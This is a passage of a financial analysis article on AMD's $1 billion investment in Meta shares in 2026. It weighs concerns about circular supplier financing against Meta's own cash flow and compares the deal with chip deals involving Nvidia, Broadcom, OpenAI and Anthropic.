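AMD's $1 billion is about 0.7% of the $135 billion to $145 billion that Meta expects to spend on capital projects in 2026. But Meta may not receive the money until late 2027, so its commitments for that year are a better comparison. Meta had $454.5 billion of non-cancelable contractual commitments at the end of September, including $121.4 billion due in 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of its quarterly report. AMD's money would cover 0.8% of the 2027 amount. Meta made those commitments before the chipmakers' interest in its shares became public.

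The main evidence against the charge that suppliers are funding Meta is the cash from its own business. In the first nine months of 2026, Meta generated $96.9 billion of operating cash and spent $83.0 billion on capital projects, leaving $13.9 billion despite the shortfall in the third quarter. It also borrowed $24.9 billion. Stopping share buybacks, on which it had spent $26.2 billion in the same months of 2025, freed about 26 times as much money as AMD is investing.

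Even so, Meta may spend more in 2026 than its business generates, and it can't cover such gaps from savings forever. If its spending keeps growing, it will need outside money, though not AMD's $1 billion in particular.

Suppliers' money might matter more in future. Ryan Lee of Direxion pointed to the scarcity of capital, and Bob Lang, the options trader, told MarketWatch it was unclear how much longer debt investors would be willing to lend as much as Meta and its peers need. If lenders pull back, chipmakers could end up providing the financing to protect their sales.

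The charge of supplier financing would be much stronger if AMD or Nvidia bought heavily in a sale of Meta stock that other investors were avoiding. In October, however, investors ordered far more of Meta's common stock than was on sale. That demand is a weaker guide to the $60 billion of Class C stock that Meta wants to sell from 2027, because the same investors may want less after a first large purchase.

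### Whether the money had conditions

AMD agreed to the same price and terms as other investors. Cape Fear Advisors contrasts this with the penny warrant, saying that equity passed between the two companies twice in eight months "and only once carried a concession".

This makes the purchase a weak way to win orders. If AMD had cut $1 billion from the price of its GPUs, Meta would have been $1 billion better off. When AMD buys shares at the market price, Meta gives up stock worth roughly what AMD pays. Meta gains only the convenience of one more buyer in a sale that was already oversubscribed.

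An informal understanding is harder to rule out. AMD may have bought the shares to please an important customer, and companies that work together this closely would not need to put that in writing. But Nvidia, AMD's main rival for Meta's GPU orders, pledged three times as much to the same sale. If Meta rewarded its investors with orders, AMD's $1 billion would have given it no advantage over Nvidia.

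The February warrant is openly conditional on Meta's purchases. Each one brings Meta closer to more AMD stock, which gives it "an extraordinary incentive to keep buying AMD chips", according to The Daily Upside. The warrant can be defended as a volume discount, which is common in any industry that sells in bulk. But unlike an ordinary discount, it becomes more valuable as AMD's share price rises, so Meta has a reason to want AMD to succeed and might choose AMD's GPUs even when another company's are slightly better or cheaper.

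That incentive has limits. When the companies announced the warrant, Meta's infrastructure chief, Santosh Janardhan, told reporters that Meta would keep buying from other vendors and developing its own processors, according to Virginia Business. Meta's plans for more Nvidia hardware in October are consistent with that.

### Whether AMD's sales overstate demand

Buying Meta's shares could raise AMD's revenue only indirectly, through orders that Meta would not otherwise have placed. In the worst case, Meta would spend the whole $1 billion on such orders. AMD expects revenue of about $17 billion in the fourth quarter, or $68 billion over a year at that pace, so the extra orders would be at most 1.5% of a year's sales. If Meta divided the $1 billion like the rest of its spending, as estimated earlier, they would be less than 0.2%.

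The warrant could distort demand more. Accounting rules partly address this by treating the warrant as a discount, but they don't adjust the number of gigawatts planned. Meta agreed to a plan for six gigawatts knowing that it could receive 160 million AMD shares along the way, and nobody outside the companies knows how much it would have planned to buy without them. Meta had deployed hundreds of megawatts of Instinct GPUs before the warrant existed, which is good evidence of independent demand, but at a far smaller scale.

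Devon Coombs, a finance professor at Santa Clara, asked how much demand is independent of suppliers' money, a question that applies most to AMD here. Meta's share sale seemed to Coombs a reasonable way to manage such large investments, but the wider set of deals was a concern, and AMD has several of them. Of the five companies that had Helios racks online by November, AMD has given warrants to two, Meta and OpenAI, and has promised to invest in a third, Anthropic. A reader of AMD's results cannot tell how much of its GPU revenue comes from customers with such arrangements.

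In Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia's web of AI bets* (2026), Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, contrasted CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and buys Nvidia chips with Nvidia's money, with Microsoft, which buys them because a chain of customers is willing to pay for the results. He considered Microsoft's kind of demand better. Meta is closer to Microsoft because its money comes mostly from advertisers who have no connection with AMD.

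But the chain is harder to follow at Meta than at a company that charges for AI directly. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic charges by the token, while Meta does not charge by usage for its consumer products and any return appears in its advertising business. It is difficult to say how much of that advertising revenue came from a particular GPU. Meta can clearly pay for AMD's chips without AMD's help, but the chips may not earn back what they cost.

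In the same article, Paulo Carvão, a senior fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, saw nothing inherently wrong with Nvidia helping its clients, but thought closer relationships made it harder to tell whether demand was sustainable. His point applies to AMD too, though more to its warrants than to a small purchase of publicly traded shares.

### How the other chip deals compare

| Deal | Who funds whom | What the customer buys | Condition on the funding |
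|---|---|---|---|
| AMD and Meta, October 2026 | AMD buys $1 billion of Meta shares | No new volume | None disclosed |
| Nvidia and Meta, October 2026 | Nvidia buys $3 billion of Meta shares | More Rubin GPUs, Vera CPUs and networking, with no quantity | None disclosed |
| Broadcom and Meta, October 2026 | Broadcom may buy up to about $1 billion of Meta shares | Custom chips, under an existing deal | None disclosed; non-binding interest |
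| AMD and OpenAI, October 2025 | AMD gives OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares | Instinct GPUs | GPU purchases and AMD's share price |
| AMD and Anthropic, July 2026 | AMD is to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic | Up to two gigawatts of Instinct GPUs | Not disclosed |

Nvidia's purchase is the closest match to AMD's. In a release dated 26 October, Nvidia described Meta's plans to use more of its hardware and then said it would invest $3 billion "in addition". Deutscher called the investment part of the expanded partnership, which suggests a tighter link than the release does. Meta only "intends" to expand its use of Nvidia's systems, and the release neither gives a quantity nor makes the investment depend on orders.

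On a strict view of circularity, Nvidia's investment in Meta is more circular than AMD's. Nvidia is investing three times as much, and it announced the investment together with plans for further purchases. Meta also runs its largest AI cluster on Nvidia GPUs, so Nvidia is likely to receive more of any extra dollar Meta spends than AMD is. But $3 billion is only about 2% of Meta's capital spending for 2026, and Nvidia, like AMD, invested alongside many other buyers.

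Broadcom's part is the least certain because its $1 billion is an upper limit, not a pledge. It already has a long-term reason to support Meta, since its deal to supply Meta with custom AI chips runs through 2029, according to *NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom May Invest in Meta, Their Own Biggest Customer* (Jadeja, 2026).

AMD's deal with OpenAI is nearer to the extreme case. The warrant has almost the same design as Meta's and gives OpenAI until 5 October 2030 to exercise it, according to Filings Digest (2026), a newsletter on company filings. But Meta had a large and profitable advertising business before it bought its first AI chip, while OpenAI has relied on investors to pay for much of its growth. Stock that OpenAI can sell may therefore significantly affect how many GPUs it can afford. The shares vest as OpenAI buys GPUs, so AMD's support is also conditional on its own sales.

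In July, AMD (2026) announced that Anthropic would deploy up to two gigawatts of its GPUs in Helios racks, starting in the first half of 2027. In the same release, AMD committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic "in the future", without giving a date or explaining what would decide the final amount. AMD will also use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, across its engineering teams, so it will be Anthropic's supplier, investor and customer.

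Relative to the customer's orders, AMD's planned investment in Anthropic is much larger than its investment in Meta. If a gigawatt costs Anthropic the same $10 billion to $17 billion, two would cost $20 billion to $34 billion, and AMD's $5 billion would equal 15% to 25% of that. Its $1 billion in Meta equals 6% to 10% of the first gigawatt alone and less than 2% of all six. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defends investments in AI developers by saying that these are the first startups to need tens of billions of dollars to get going. That is a reasonable case for funding them, but it implies that they couldn't buy so many chips without outside money, whereas Meta could.

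Nvidia has gone further than buying shares by promising to pay for up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's computing capacity if nobody else wants it, according to Hürriyet Daily News. A supplier is most likely to have to pay on such a promise when demand is weak, which is when it can least afford to. AMD's investment in Meta contains no such promise, so AMD can't lose more than its $1 billion.

Michael Cusumano, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, thought Nvidia was smart to invest its profits in infrastructure tied to purchases of its own equipment. If it ran its own data centers instead, it would compete with its biggest customers and might attract antitrust complaints. This justification is weaker for AMD, whose net income in the third quarter was $2.4 billion. For AMD, $1 billion is a sizable sum that it could have spent on engineers, scarce manufacturing capacity or stock buybacks.

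### What AMD risks by owning Meta shares

Meta was already AMD's second-largest customer in February, according to The Edge Singapore, and the supply agreement was going to increase AMD's dependence on it. Holding Meta's shares adds to that risk, because if weak demand for AI led Meta to cut its spending, AMD could lose orders just as its Meta shares fell in value.

The lost orders would hurt far more. Suppose Meta's shares fell by 30% and Meta bought half a gigawatt less from AMD than planned:

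- Loss on the shares: 30% of $1 billion = $300 million
- Lost revenue: half of $10 billion to $17 billion = $5 billion to $8.5 billion
- Lost operating profit, at the 34% margin of AMD's data-center business: $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion

The investment would add roughly 10% to 18% to the damage from the lost orders. Those orders would more likely come from later gigawatts than from the first, which is binding.

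AMD would not necessarily suffer both losses at once. Jadeja lists Meta's high capital spending and negative free cash flow among the reasons its stock might do badly. If Meta cut its spending to please investors, its shares might rise while AMD's sales fell, and the gain on the investment would offset a little of the lost sales. AMD would suffer both losses if Meta cut spending because its AI products had disappointed or its advertising had weakened.

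If Meta buys fewer GPUs, AMD may lose money on its Meta shares, but less of the warrant vests, so AMD's shareholders keep more of their company. The avoided dilution would be poor compensation for lost sales, but at late-October prices it could easily be worth more than any loss on the Meta shares.

In July, a report that Meta was planning a cloud business to sell access to AI computing power set off a fall in AI hardware stocks (Cao, 2026, *AI computing xstock panic over Meta rumour ‘erroneous’, analysts say*). Investors feared that there was too much hardware, but the research firm SemiAnalysis called that reading a mistake and predicted that Meta's purchases would "accelerate, not slow down". Meta has since raised the lower end of its 2026 spending forecast, which fits the prediction.

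Carvão worried about a wider version of this risk. If demand for AI disappoints, he said, spending cuts could hit chipmakers, data-center builders and their financiers at the same time. AMD is a chipmaker and now, in a small way, a financier. Its Meta shares are easy to sell unless it has promised to hold them. Its future stake in Anthropic could be larger and, depending on when AMD buys it, harder to sell in a crisis.

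### How investors and analysts reacted

Meta's stock had been falling before the share sale became public. Jadeja reports that it fell 9.4% in a week and 13.7% in a month, to $642.62. That price matches the close on Friday 23 October, three days before Meta launched the offering. Jadeja links the fall to Meta's negative free cash flow. Meta's earnings had also missed expectations because the legal charge reduced them from $7.40 to $3.83 a share.

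The stock fell another 1.9% on Monday, before AMD had disclosed an amount, and slipped to $620 on Tuesday. Shares often fall when a company sells many new ones below the market price, so the $625 offering price is a more likely explanation for Tuesday's decline than anything AMD announced.

Jadeja kept a buy rating on Meta, with a price target of $804. The target comes from a model based on Meta's earnings, other analysts' targets and market trends. The model's listed inputs do not include investment by suppliers, so the target does not measure the merits of AMD's deal. Ralph Schackart of William Blair expected Meta to build a profitable AI business eventually, "although the path may not be linear". He was judging Meta's whole financing plan, of which AMD's investment makes up about 1%.

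AMD's stock rose 8% in February in response to six gigawatts of possible orders and a warrant. The October announcement included neither, so the February rise is not evidence of how investors valued the $1 billion investment.

Investors sometimes sell suppliers' shares over concerns about circular financing. Broadcom's shares slid in early October because of such concerns about its dealings with Anthropic, according to Sirois (2026) in *Here's Why I'm Buying Broadcom*, though he kept buying more. Shares in CoreWeave, and in Nebius and IREN, two similar companies with links to Nvidia, fell by at least 30% that month as investors worried about tighter credit for AI projects.

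The size of the Meta investment doesn't explain why AMD's stock fell almost 11% on 30 October, three days after the announcement. The fall took about $100 billion off AMD's market value, while losing the entire $1 billion investment would have cost its shareholders about 60 cents a share.
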